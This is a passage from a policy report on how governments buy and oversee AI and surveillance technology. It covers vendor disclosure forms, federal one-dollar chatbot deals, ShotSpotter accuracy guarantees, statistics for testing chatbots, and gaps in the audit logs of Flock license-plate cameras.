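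Two of the GovAI Coalition's templates matter most for bargaining. The *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, on topics such as what the system is for, which settings a customer can change, and what data the vendor trained it on. The Vendor Agreement contains ready-made contract clauses, including a duty to remedy AI incidents.

Vendors have largely accepted the FactSheet form, but many disclose little in it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed sheets from 1 to 3 on how much they disclosed. Sixteen earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods," and ten more described the type of data but rarely its source. Twenty-one sheets reported no performance results, and 18 of those named or alluded to a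 measure without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare products' scores.

The researchers also interviewed nine vendors and ten public employees to find out why. One reason is that the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them as advertisements. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs." Vendors also feared that public records requests would reveal technical details to competitors. Others couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's model and had never seen its training data. A questionnaire sent to an integrator has the same limitation as a contract clause, because the agency has no direct relationship with the developer.

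Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, which might have made them lenient, but their findings are unflattering. The 39 sheets may also make vendors in general look better than they are, since they come from companies willing to submit one. The researchers conclude that cities should treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and do their evaluation by other means, such as audits or pilots. Cities can still use a vague answer. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "mandatory human review," the city can ask who does the reviewing and write the reply into the contract.

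The Vendor Agreement would bind a company more tightly, but there is less evidence on it. Johnson and colleagues found that most cities planned to adopt selected parts of the coalition's templates instead of the whole set, but did not report how many vendors signed the terms. Neither template helps a city much when it buys with a purchasing card or copies a contract that another government has already negotiated.

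### One-dollar AI

The federal government has far more buying power than any city, and in 2025 it used that power mainly to get a low price. GSA's OneGov program, launched that April, deals directly with technology companies on behalf of all agencies. In August it reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Agencies could get a year of ChatGPT for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through the program, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

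Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued that such deals increase the government's leverage. When agencies negotiate separately, she said, they end up with different terms and "we really don't have the weight of the federal government" behind them.

Tillipman thinks the discounts will weaken agencies' bargaining power. In a March 2026 paper she compared them to loss leaders, the goods a store sells cheaply to bring shoppers in. Federal procurement rules have long warned about "buying-in," where a company bids below cost and expects to recover the money later through contract changes or follow-on contracts. An agency can export its files from a chatbot fairly easily, but its staff will have spent a year building prompts, projects and habits around the tool. She called this behavioral lock-in, and warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

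Renewals have since begun, and they allow a partial test. OpenAI's new deal replaced the $1 price with half-price billing for actual use, with no access fee or minimum spend (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, 2026), then moved to a 40% discount on usage, also with no minimum (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its 47-cent price through two extensions, the latest to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

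These terms are better than a captive customer would expect. An agency with no minimum commitment can cut its spending whenever it likes. But half price is still far more than $1. An agency whose 10,000 employees each use $10 worth of the service a month at list price would pay $600,000 a year with the 50% discount. Costs are also harder to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. ProPublica quotes a GSA warning that usage costs "can grow quickly" without monitoring.

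The terms other than price matter more for safety. The OpenAI terms that Will reports cover price, staff training and the protection of government data, but not performance testing. Agencies probably had the most leverage to ask for a testing clause in 2025, when the companies wanted millions of federal employees to start using their products and agencies didn't yet rely on any of them. Competition restores some of that leverage, since several companies offer similar models. GSA's platform, USAi, lets agencies use models from more than one company, though GSA stopped offering it free in September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

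### Do public terms change the private market?

Supporters of procurement as a policy tool often make a larger claim: that what a government demands for itself, vendors will end up giving everyone. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) puts it this way for the Pentagon, whose contract requirements "can become de facto rules" outside the military. The argument needs three premises:

1. The government is a large enough customer that the vendor will change its product to keep the business.
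2. Giving the change to everyone costs the vendor less than maintaining a separate government version.
3. Other customers can see the change, and want it or come to expect it.

The best evidence on whether purchasing terms spread comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new municipal buildings to be green, usually as measured by LEED, a rating system that awards points for design and environmental performance. The requirements didn't apply to private developers, but private developers adopted LEED faster in these cities than in cities without such a policy that were similar in size, demographics and environmental preferences. Developers in neighboring cities that had no part in the decision also adopted LEED faster than those in their own matched controls.

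A city that passes a green-building rule may already have greener developers, and matching can't fully rule that out. The result for neighboring cities helps, because those cities hadn't chosen the policy. The effect was also no larger in greener cities, which counts against the explanation that the policies mostly raised awareness among people already inclined to care.

They think instead that developers were waiting for architects and contractors to learn LEED, while architects and contractors were waiting for developers to ask for it. A guaranteed stream of municipal projects gave the professionals a reason to get accredited, and private developers could then hire them. To check that influence ran in both directions, they looked for outside causes of each, using policies in distant cities to predict the local supply of accredited professionals and new construction to predict LEED adoption.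 Supply and adoption each increased the other, as this explanation requires.

Simcoe and Toffel also say their result might not carry over where the government buys only a small share of the product, adopters get little direct benefit, or the standard is already mature. Governments paid for 26% of maintenance and repair construction in the United States, and an AI company may depend on them much less. Baker Botts suggests that strict terms could make GSA's channel uneconomic for companies that get only a fraction of their revenue from federal sales, in which case the vendor would leave instead of changing its product. On maturity, though, AI looks more like LEED in its early years, because buyers haven't settled on a standard way to test a chatbot.

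Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that government purchasing terms spread to private buyers. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the standard, and the label later became common on consumer electronics. Simcoe and Toffel cite earlier work suggesting that the government's preference increased innovation in efficient electronics. But private buyers of efficient computers also save on electricity, so the label had a selling point that an audit right lacks. As a closer parallel to their own finding, Simcoe and Toffel cite a study in which government purchases of cars that could run on ethanol led local filling stations to supply more of the fuel.

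The rules on commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for secretly breaking into phones, work differently. Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from using spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of misuse by foreign governments. It also directs officials to consider whether the vendor has addressed those risks, such as by canceling contracts with abusive customers. This gives a vendor that wants American business a reason to drop such customers, so the order doesn't depend on a better product spreading through the market. The first premise is also easier to satisfy here, because governments are the main customers for spyware.

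The order's results have been mixed. In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. Wired reported that the White House was reviewing whether the deal complied with the order, and ICE told the company to stop work. In early 2025, WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists, and the Guardian reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy. The order was meant to encourage such decisions, although bad publicity alone might have led to this one. ICE lifted the stop-work order in August 2025, under a new administration, even though the executive order had not been revoked, which shows that the strictness of such an exclusion depends on the officials who apply it.

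For AI, the second premise may matter most, and it divides contract terms into two groups. Some terms change the model itself. If a government persuaded a developer to train its model to refuse a class of dangerous requests, the developer might well keep that behavior for everyone, because training a second model is expensive. Other terms, such as a monthly log, a right to inspect or a fee reduction, concern one customer's use of the model. Most safety clauses that a contracting officer can write belong to this second group. These terms cost the vendor something for every customer who gets them, so it has no reason to offer them to anyone who doesn't ask. Vendors also already sell government editions, such as Claude for Government and Gemini for Government, where they can keep special terms separate.

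The third premise is weak too. A LEED building gets a plaque, often in the lobby, and an entry in a public database, but a private company can't easily see what a city negotiated with its chatbot vendor. The coalition's registry makes FactSheets visible, but many of them contain little to copy. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted an outside body to certify AI products, which would give other buyers something like the plaque.

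Terms can spread quickly across government. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard appeared in GSA's first draft clause within about two months, though not in the second draft. The Pentagon's decisions can also affect private customers. Axios reported that, according to a lawyer for Anthropic, at least 100 customers asked to pause or cancel contracts after the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. But those customers were reacting to a blacklisting, which is a much less targeted measure than a purchasing term.

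If AI follows the LEED pattern, the use of outside evaluators may spread first. A federal agency that pays them to grade its chatbot every month gives them a reason to hire staff and write question sets. A hospital or bank could then hire the same evaluators, even if the vendor never offers it the agency's contract terms. This requires agencies to pay for regular testing, and a dollar-a-year deal doesn't by itself provide for that.

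## Testing requirements and accuracy promises

An agency that gets a testing clause, or hires an outside evaluator, still has to decide when to test and what the vendor loses if the product fails. Contracts often use "testing" loosely to mean a pre-award test, an acceptance test, continuing evaluation or a performance guarantee, each of which needs its own wording.

### Tests before and after signing

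A pre-award test takes place before the government has chosen a vendor. Every bidder's product gets the same questions, and a bad result costs the bidder the sale. For the hypothetical city's benefits chatbot, the solicitation could read:

> Each bidder shall give the City ten days' access to its chatbot. City staff will ask every chatbot the same 600 questions. The City will reject any bid whose chatbot answers fewer than 540 correctly.

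Vendors are most willing to cooperate at this stage because they don't yet have the contract. But the product tested may be a demonstration version that the vendor's engineers have tuned for the test.

An acceptance test comes after signing, on the system the vendor has actually installed, and the natural consequence of failure is that the city doesn't pay:

> The City owes no fee until the installed chatbot has answered at least 285 of 300 new questions correctly. After a third failed attempt, the City may cancel without charge.

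A chatbot that is right only 92% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing this test on a single attempt, and nearly a 9% chance if the vendor is allowed three attempts.

Continuing evaluation means measuring the system repeatedly during the contract, as in the earlier example where city staff graded 400 exchanges a month. A bad grade has no consequence unless the contract specifies one, and GSA's clause sets no score that triggers a remedy. A performance guarantee is a promised level of performance with a remedy attached, such as the 70% fee in the same example. If the buyer doesn't do its own evaluation, it has to rely on the vendor's report of whether the guarantee was met.

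When a product is hard to test in a demonstration, a government can use a short trial contract instead. Sacramento's city council authorized a gunshot detection system for one year in 2015 to test its effectiveness, then approved expansions in 2016 and 2017 based on its accuracy and reliability (City of Sacramento, 2025). If the trial had gone badly, the council could have declined to buy more.

### The 90 percent promise in Chicago

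Sacramento tried ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that police departments use to locate gunfire. Software flags a loud bang and locates it from when the sound reaches several sensors. A reviewer at the company, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in August 2018 and became the company's largest customer. A city official later attached the contract to Walker's *Request for Information from Annual Appropriation Committee Hearing* (2022), a set of answers to aldermen.

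Chicago awarded this contract without competition, under an ordinance that lets the city base a contract on another government's, in this case Louisville's. As a result, no rival product had to undergo a test before the award. The acceptance test was also weak. Areas where the sensors already ran needed no new test, and in new areas the company itself certified in writing that its installation met the criteria.

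The performance guarantee looked much stronger. The company promised to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 meters, to review 90% of incidents within 60 seconds, and to keep the service available 99.9% of the time. The detection promise excluded silenced weapons, small-caliber rounds, and shots fired from doorways or vehicles. It also excluded New Year's Eve, Independence Day, and the 48 hours on either side of each, when the company filters out fireworks. These exclusions have technical reasons, and the contract states them clearly.

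The trouble is in the formula:

> Performance rate = accurately located ÷ (accurately located + missed + mislocated)

A missed shooting lowered the score only if the police had physical or other credible evidence of it and told the company. The formula did not count false alarms, such as when the system sent officers to a firecracker, as errors.

They may even have raised the score. The contract required evidence for a miss but was less clear about whether a hit needed any. It defined an accurate location by the "confirmed" position of the shooter, which suggests that someone had to verify the shooting, but it described hits only as "gunfire incidents." The quarterly guarantee applied only if the count reached ten incidents per square mile, or about 1,000 across Chicago's 100 square miles. Police recorded roughly 750 outdoor gun crimes a quarter in the covered districts in 2023 and 2024.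 If only those counted, the sample would usually have been too small for the guarantee to apply.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference, as rough arithmetic for 2023 shows. Type Investigations (2024), working with the newspaper South Side Weekly, found that police emailed the company at least 575 times that year about missed or mislocated shootings. There were about 42,000 alerts a year. If every alert counts as a hit, the performance rate is 42,000 out of 42,575, or 98.6%. Measured against only the roughly 3,000 outdoor gun crimes recorded that year, the same 575 errors give a rate of about 81%. New York City's dispute over its MyCity chatbot also centered on what to divide by.

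The remedy was small. The city earned a credit only in a quarter when the company missed at least two of its three promises, so the company owed no credit for poor detection if it met the other two, on review speed and uptime. The credit was one free week for the affected area, worth about $125,000 if that area was the whole city, compared with a quarterly bill of about $1.6 million. The city could collect it only as a discount on a future renewal. Chicago's contract had other remedies, including a warranty against defects that impaired the promised service, but the city had to prove a breach to use them.

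### Disputed numbers

Reporters at Type Investigations and South Side Weekly matched alerts to police records of outdoor gun crimes from January 2023 to August 2024. They accepted any alert within half a mile and an hour of the crime, a far looser standard than the contract's 25 meters. The average detection rate was still only about 78%, and it did not reach 90% in any month. The police department's spreadsheet showed no alert for 41% of fatal and nonfatal shootings in the covered area. In another police analysis, which South Side Weekly obtained, the detection rate was about 80%.

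These figures don't prove a breach, because they cover only crimes that police knew about, while the contract covered all detectable gunfire. SoundThinking called the reporters' data selective and misleading. It also said the police had never found a failure to meet the contract, "even though the city had a direct financial incentive" to find one. That incentive was weak because a credit was worth so little.

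According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, SoundThinking's more flattering figure of 97% accuracy comes from a study the company commissioned, which used errors police had reported to the company instead of testing the system independently.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined what police found after 50,176 alerts sent officers out between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The office also found officers citing frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone, a burden on residents that no accuracy formula would include.

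SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked. The company is right that the report can't settle the tool's accuracy. The inspector general's office itself warned that poor police records might make it impossible to judge the system's value reliably.

New York's 2014 contract had no detection standard until the police renewed it in 2021. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that the new formula counted every alert the company sent as a success, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. Even so, Manhattan fell below the 90% target in eight months of 2022, which the company attributed to noise and dense buildings. New York's remedy was better than Chicago's. If a borough missed the target in two months of a quarter,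 the city was due a credit of two weeks' fees for that borough. Manhattan's scores would have triggered credits in the second and third quarters of 2022.

The auditors then found that between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months they sampled were confirmed as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13%. They judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not tell what had happened in the other 771.

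The police objected that an unconfirmed alert may still have been a real shot, and that later evidence sometimes confirms one. The objection is fair, but it also shows how little the police knew about the alerts' accuracy. June's figures are consistent with gunfire having caused anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts. A controlled test would narrow that range. Officers could fire weapons and set off fireworks at times and places the company did not know in advance, then count the missed shots and false alarms.

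The department rejected the comptroller's advice to evaluate the system further before renewing the contract. According to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the comptroller later refused to register a proposed extension, partly because it would have run past the renewal period the contract allowed.

### How Chicago's contract ended

Chicago never declared the company in breach. In December 2020, eight months before the inspector general's report came out, the city used its option to extend the contract to August 2023. Brandon Johnson was then elected mayor after promising to drop the system, and in February 2024 his office announced that the city would not renew the contract.

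The city still paid a premium to keep the sensors on through that summer's Democratic National Convention. FOX 32 Chicago's *City of Chicago extends contract with ShotSpotter through September* reports that the two sides agreed on the extension hours before the contract was due to expire. The extension kept the service running until September 22, 2024, and the police stopped receiving alerts the next day. It also allowed two more months for the transition.

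Johnson's stated reasons were that the system had neither reduced violence nor led to more arrests. The contract promised neither result, so a perfect score on its accuracy formula would not have addressed his objections. Supporters on the city council valued the system for getting officers to victims sooner, which the formula didn't measure either. Police records partly supported each side. Between December 2020 and May 2024, officers helped 498 gunshot victims after an alert, and in 30 of those cases nobody had called 911.

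Hours before the ShotSpotter shutdown, Chicago began looking for technology that could detect incidents with 95% accuracy. More than two years later, it still had no replacement. Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, reported that aldermen had voted in November to give the procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. San Diego, Dayton and Charlotte let their contracts lapse, while Phoenix renewed its contract for $6 million despite limited evidence that the technology works, according to Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*.

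### Why unmeasured quality can fall

The comptroller's auditors argued that New York's contract gave the company an incentive to over-report. If a reviewer sends a borderline sound to the police, it can't count as a miss, and the company faces no penalty if it was a firework. Chicago's contract went further by requiring reviewers to send an alert, labeled "possible gunfire," when they were unsure.

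The economics paper *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) gives a more general account of this problem. It analyzes when a government should hire a contractor rather than do the work itself. The argument starts from incomplete contracts, which leave out some aspects of quality because the parties can't describe them well enough for a court to enforce. Whoever runs the service decides everything the contract leaves open.

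A contractor can then put effort into cutting costs, and it keeps the savings. Suppose *e* units of effort, at one dollar each, save *c(e)* and do *b(e)* worth of damage to quality. The public is best off if the contractor stops when one more unit of effort saves a dollar more than the damage it does, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. But the contractor doesn't bear the damage, so it continues until *c′(e) = 1* and cuts too much. It also has too little reason to improve quality, because it must bargain for a higher price and give up part of the gain. A government manager has less incentive to do either, so public provision means less harmful cost-cutting but also less innovation. The main example is private prisons, where savings on guards' pay and training could lead to more violence.

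The argument holds only if the contractor saves money by reducing some aspect of quality, that aspect is missing from the contract or impossible to prove, and competition is too weak for the contractor to lose business over it.

Something similar happened in Chicago in December 2022, when the system missed a 55-round shooting that wounded two men. In an email published by South Side Weekly, a company vice president wrote that a city official wanted an explanation, but "I cannot tell him that we have a bunch of down sensors." He added that the company lacked the resources to service its largest customer. Sensor upkeep costs money, and the city could not easily tell when the company fell behind on it. The contract required the company to warn the city of any failure that affected its ability to meet the detection standard. It is arguable whether a few broken sensors met that description, and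 the city could hardly enforce the requirement without knowing about them.

False alarms fit the theory less well. Cities could have included them in the contract's formula, since New York's auditors estimated the confirmed share of alerts from police records. Better drafting could therefore close much of this gap. Police departments may also prefer extra alerts to missed victims, in which case the false alarms are partly what the buyer wanted. Nobody has shown that the formula made the company's reviewers less careful. Testing this would take a comparison with cities whose contracts penalize false alarms.

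Competition and reputation could also restrain a vendor, but a renewal every few years is a slow way to punish one for broken sensors. SoundThinking did lose Chicago, but after an election. Many cities can't realistically run the service in-house either, since most of those Johnson and colleagues studied could not build AI tools. A city can more easily score misses and false alarms together and inspect the equipment itself.

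### How many clean trials are enough

Accuracy thresholds like 90 or 95 percent suit frequent errors, which show up in a few hundred trials. Rare, serious errors are much harder to rule out. If the hypothetical city asks its chatbot 200 questions and none of the answers is dangerous, the chatbot might still give dangerous answers too rarely for that test to catch.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05* gives approximately *p = 3/n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

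| Trials with no failures | Failure rates the test rules out |
|---|---|
| 200 | Above about 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 |

A chatbot that answers 30,000 questions a month with a 1.5% failure rate would give 450 dangerous answers a month, but it would still have about a 5% chance of passing the 200-question test without an error. At two minutes per answer, grading 30,000 trials by hand would take 1,000 hours. A second AI model could grade them faster, but its error rate might be higher than the chatbot's failure rate.

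The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Two hundred rewordings of one question about rent help are closer to one trial than to 200. A random sample of ordinary questions also reveals little about how the chatbot responds to users who are trying to make it misbehave.

The city can get more from a small test by concentrating on dangerous cases. If one conversation in 500 involves a resident about to lose their home, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in 5% of those, the overall rate of such failures is 1 in 10,000, and a general test would probably miss them. But a test of 200 eviction questions would find about ten. To convert that result into an overall rate, the city needs logs showing how often such conversations occur. This method works only if someone has thought of the danger, a limitation that is a greater problem for the catastrophic risks of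 frontier models.

The Alaska Court System cut back its testing of a chatbot for people handling probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property, because checking the answers took too long. Staff had written 91 test questions and reduced the list to 16. According to *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (NBC News, 2026), the project was planned for three months and took more than a year. In testing, the chatbot referred people to the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, though the state has no law school.

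Staff chose those 16 questions deliberately and included some the chatbot had previously got wrong, so the list was more useful for catching known errors than a random sample of the same size. A perfect score on 16 random questions would have ruled out only failure rates above about 17%. Because of the tests, the court held back the release and gave up hope that the chatbot could match its human staff. New York City, by contrast, learned of MyCity's illegal advice only after launch.

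### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. A developer may later retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or adjust its filters, and the vendor may load new documents. After any of these changes, 30,000 trials without a failure on the old version no longer put an upper limit on the new version's failure rate. Small changes probably leave most answers the same, but that is an assumption the city has not tested. Chicago's sensors raise a similar problem, because a network that passed its acceptance test changes when some of its sensors stop working.

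Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive. A cheaper method is to put the same questions to both versions and examine the answers that changed. Suppose the old chatbot gets 380 of 400 questions right and the new one gets 368. If staff had used a different set of 400 questions for each version, a gap that large would appear about 9 times in 100 even if the two were equally good. With the same questions, staff can see that 20 answers went from right to wrong and only 8 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would appear only about 4 times in 100.

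The vendor can find reused test questions in its logs, so the city should keep some questions in reserve and replace the rest regularly. It should also ask important questions more than once, because MyCity's answers were inconsistent.

The contract has to say what happens in the meantime. For the hypothetical city, it could read:

> Any change to the model, its instructions or its source documents ends the City's acceptance. The Contractor shall give the City 30 days' access to the changed version and keep the accepted version running until the changed version passes the acceptance test.

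As written, this would make the city retest the chatbot every time a clerk corrected an office's opening hours. A sensible version would exempt routine edits to documents and let the vendor fix security holes immediately, with testing afterward. The promise to keep the old version running may be harder to get, because an integrator needs a matching promise from the model's developer.

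## Audit rights, logs and disclosure

The hypothetical city can insist on retesting its chatbot after every change only if it learns about the changes. Most of the contract's other promises have the same weakness, because the vendor knows whether it is keeping them and the buyer often doesn't. Johnson and colleagues list this information gap among the three main challenges in buying AI that current reforms don't fully address. The usual answer is an audit right, whose value depends on what the buyer can inspect.

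### Four kinds of access

A city that asks for "audit rights" over its benefits chatbot could get any of four things. The vendor could write documents for the city, such as a model card or a bias assessment. It could hand over system logs, which record each question, answer, error and software version. It could supply access records, which list everyone who looked at residents' conversations and why. Or it could let an outside examiner with no stake in the sale test the system, read the code and check the logs against other evidence.

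| Access | Could reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's documents | A test the vendor never ran, an admitted weakness | Whatever the vendor left out or doesn't know |
| System logs | Wrong answers, outages, an unannounced model change | Events that the software doesn't log |
| Access records | Another agency or a vendor employee searching the data without permission | What that person did with the data, or a false reason for the search |
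| Independent inspection | False statements in the documents, missing log entries, weak security | Changes made after the inspector leaves |

The vendor produces the first three, so it largely decides what they contain. Many older audit clauses help little because they are meant for checking bills. The standard federal audit clause for negotiated contracts, for instance, mostly covers a contractor's costs and prices. Newer templates, such as the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement, add terms on auditing AI.

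The best evidence on access records comes from police cameras that read license plates.

### A town's cameras, searched from anywhere

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells license-plate readers to police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains how they work. A roadside camera photographs every passing car. Software turns each image into text, including the plate number, make, color and details like a roof rack or a broken window, and stores it in a central database. An officer can then search for a plate, or for a red pickup with a certain bumper sticker, and see where it has been. In 2025 the company had more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states.

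Each Flock customer decides who else may search its cameras. It can keep the data to itself, share it with agencies in its state or within a certain distance, approve agencies one by one, or tick a box to join National Lookup, which opens its cameras to agencies across the country. Stanley (2025) reported for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, that Flock told a US senator 75% of its police customers had joined. A town that joins relies on thousands of other agencies, with which it has no contract, to use its data properly.

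The town's contract with Flock may not have limited what the company could do, either. The ACLU's Massachusetts branch requested records from more than 80 police departments and found that Flock's default agreement gave the company a perpetual license to disclose a department's data "for investigative purposes." According to Stanley, the license applied even if the department had restricted the data to its own officers. Boston's police had noticed the clause and negotiated its removal. Flock's master agreement as of that March (Flock Safety, 2025) also let the company make any platform update it deemed "necessary or useful" for purposes including its own competitiveness.

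Some states had written their own limits. Illinois's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, in force since January 2024, bars camera operators from sharing data with "any state or local jurisdiction" for enforcing laws against abortion or investigating people over their immigration status. Out-of-state police must promise in writing, before receiving data, not to use it for either purpose. The phrase "state or local" covers a Texas sheriff more clearly than the US Border Patrol, a federal agency. Washington had no law on plate readers, but its Keep Washington Working Act limits police help with civil immigration enforcement.

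### Who noticed

Flock gives each customer two monthly reports. The Organization Audit lists searches by the customer's own staff. The Network Audit lists searches of the customer's cameras by outsiders, with the searcher's name and agency, the time, the plate, and the reason the searcher typed in. A police department that read its Network Audit each month could have seen who was using its data and, if the searchers were candid, why.

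Outsiders were the first to report a pattern. Researchers who asked to stay anonymous obtained the Danville, Illinois, police log through a public records request and gave it to 404 Media, a news site. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police made for federal agents or with a possible immigration focus. The log ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock, so officers elsewhere searched on its behalf and typed reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration."

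The same month, 404 Media found that a Texas officer had searched for a woman and given the reason "had an abortion, search for female." The sheriff said her family feared for her life. Stanley reports that records obtained later showed a "death investigation" in which the department had consulted prosecutors about charging her.

That search had reached more than 83,000 cameras, some of them in Illinois, where Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias opened an investigation. Outside agencies had searched the cameras of one village, Mount Prospect, 262 times for immigration reasons between mid-January and the end of April, according to Adams (2025), *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*. The village's system settings had let agencies in without the written promise. The village learned this from the state, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Texas sheriff's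 office accessed Mount Prospect license plate data in immigration searches*.

That June, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, called the choice of whom to share with "a local decision." In August a Colorado television station discovered that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, could search one city's cameras directly. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* then found that CBP had searched the network regularly, based on data from three police departments. One department said it hadn't known it was sharing with CBP.

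The television station WAND reported that Illinois found the same access in a check of 12 local agencies. Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut it off and said the company had broken the law, which Flock disputed. The Illinois law sets no specific penalty for a violation (Adams, 2025, *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*), so the audit finding carried no fine.

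In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Langley then acknowledged "limited pilots" with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He wrote that Flock had "communicated poorly" and hadn't built separate permissions for federal users. The pilots appeared in the logs under the label "US Border Patrol [Federal]," but customers could not have learned of them from the company's public statements, some of which he conceded were inaccurate.

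The UWCHR researchers asked 48 Washington agencies for those logs and had received records from 35 by October. Border Patrol had searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it. Renton's sharing report listed no federal agency and no organization outside Washington, yet its log contained Border Patrol searches from June 23, with "usbp" as the reason. The researchers couldn't tell whether cities like Renton had ticked the National Lookup box or whether Flock had given the agency access some other way.

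Several cities had not looked at their Network Audits. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request, saying it had never run the reports and so had no records. Five others withheld theirs, arguing that they had not reviewed the audits and that the audits were not public records. Some records officers appeared not to know how to get them. These cities had a working right to see who used their data, but they did not benefit from it because nobody had the job of using it.

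Buyers sometimes catch misuse themselves. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes how Savannah's police department fired six employees in August 2026 after learning of misuse through Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary. The department accused them of offenses such as searching for friends and family. Savannah was checking its own staff, whom it could question and dismiss, whereas Danville had no such power over an officer in Texas.

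### What the logs leave out

Even a diligent city would have had trouble with these logs. They recorded what an officer searched for, but not what the search returned or what happened next. They gave the number of networks searched without naming them. Renton's sharing report listed 91 organizations that shared with its police, while its officers' searches reached as many as 6,511 networks.

The reason field is even weaker because the person under scrutiny fills it in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out that an officer can type "investigation" or reuse the case number of a legitimate inquiry. Many of the 2025 searches were discovered only because officers saw no need to disguise them. 404 Media reported that after the publicity, authorities warned police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons.

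Publishing logs can also do harm. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that some police departments released logs without removing the license plates, which exposed millions of surveillance targets and many active investigations. In December, Flock Safety (2025) told customers that Network Audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description or the typed reason. Customers would see the searching agency, the date, an identifier for the search, and an offense type that the officer must pick from a menu.

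Flock had good reason to stop suspects from looking up whether police are following their cars, but it did so by taking information away from the buyer as well as the public. A town can no longer see in its Network Audit that one outside officer has searched the same plate forty times, as an officer stalking his ex-wife might. Flock could have kept the full log for the customer and produced a shorter one for public release.

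The menu did make some searches easier to classify. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported 38 immigration searches by Florida's fish and wildlife police in the January 2026 log of Ball State University in Indiana, with entries such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." Each search covered more than 5,000 networks. Nearly 800 of the agency's officers had joined a federal program that gives local police some immigration powers. ICE has agreements under the program in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026).

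These searches may have broken no law. Flock says it blocks immigration searches where state law forbids them and leaves the choice to customers elsewhere. But a council that asked whether federal agents would have access could have been truthfully told no, and its cameras could still have been used to help ICE. A better contract would specify who may search and for what purposes, whichever agency they work for.

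A stronger access clause might read:

> The Contractor shall record every search of City data, including searches by other agencies and by its own staff, with the searcher's identity, the plate, the stated reason and the results. It shall give the City the full record monthly. The City may ask any searching agency for proof of the reason, and the Contractor shall block an agency that does not supply it within 14 days.

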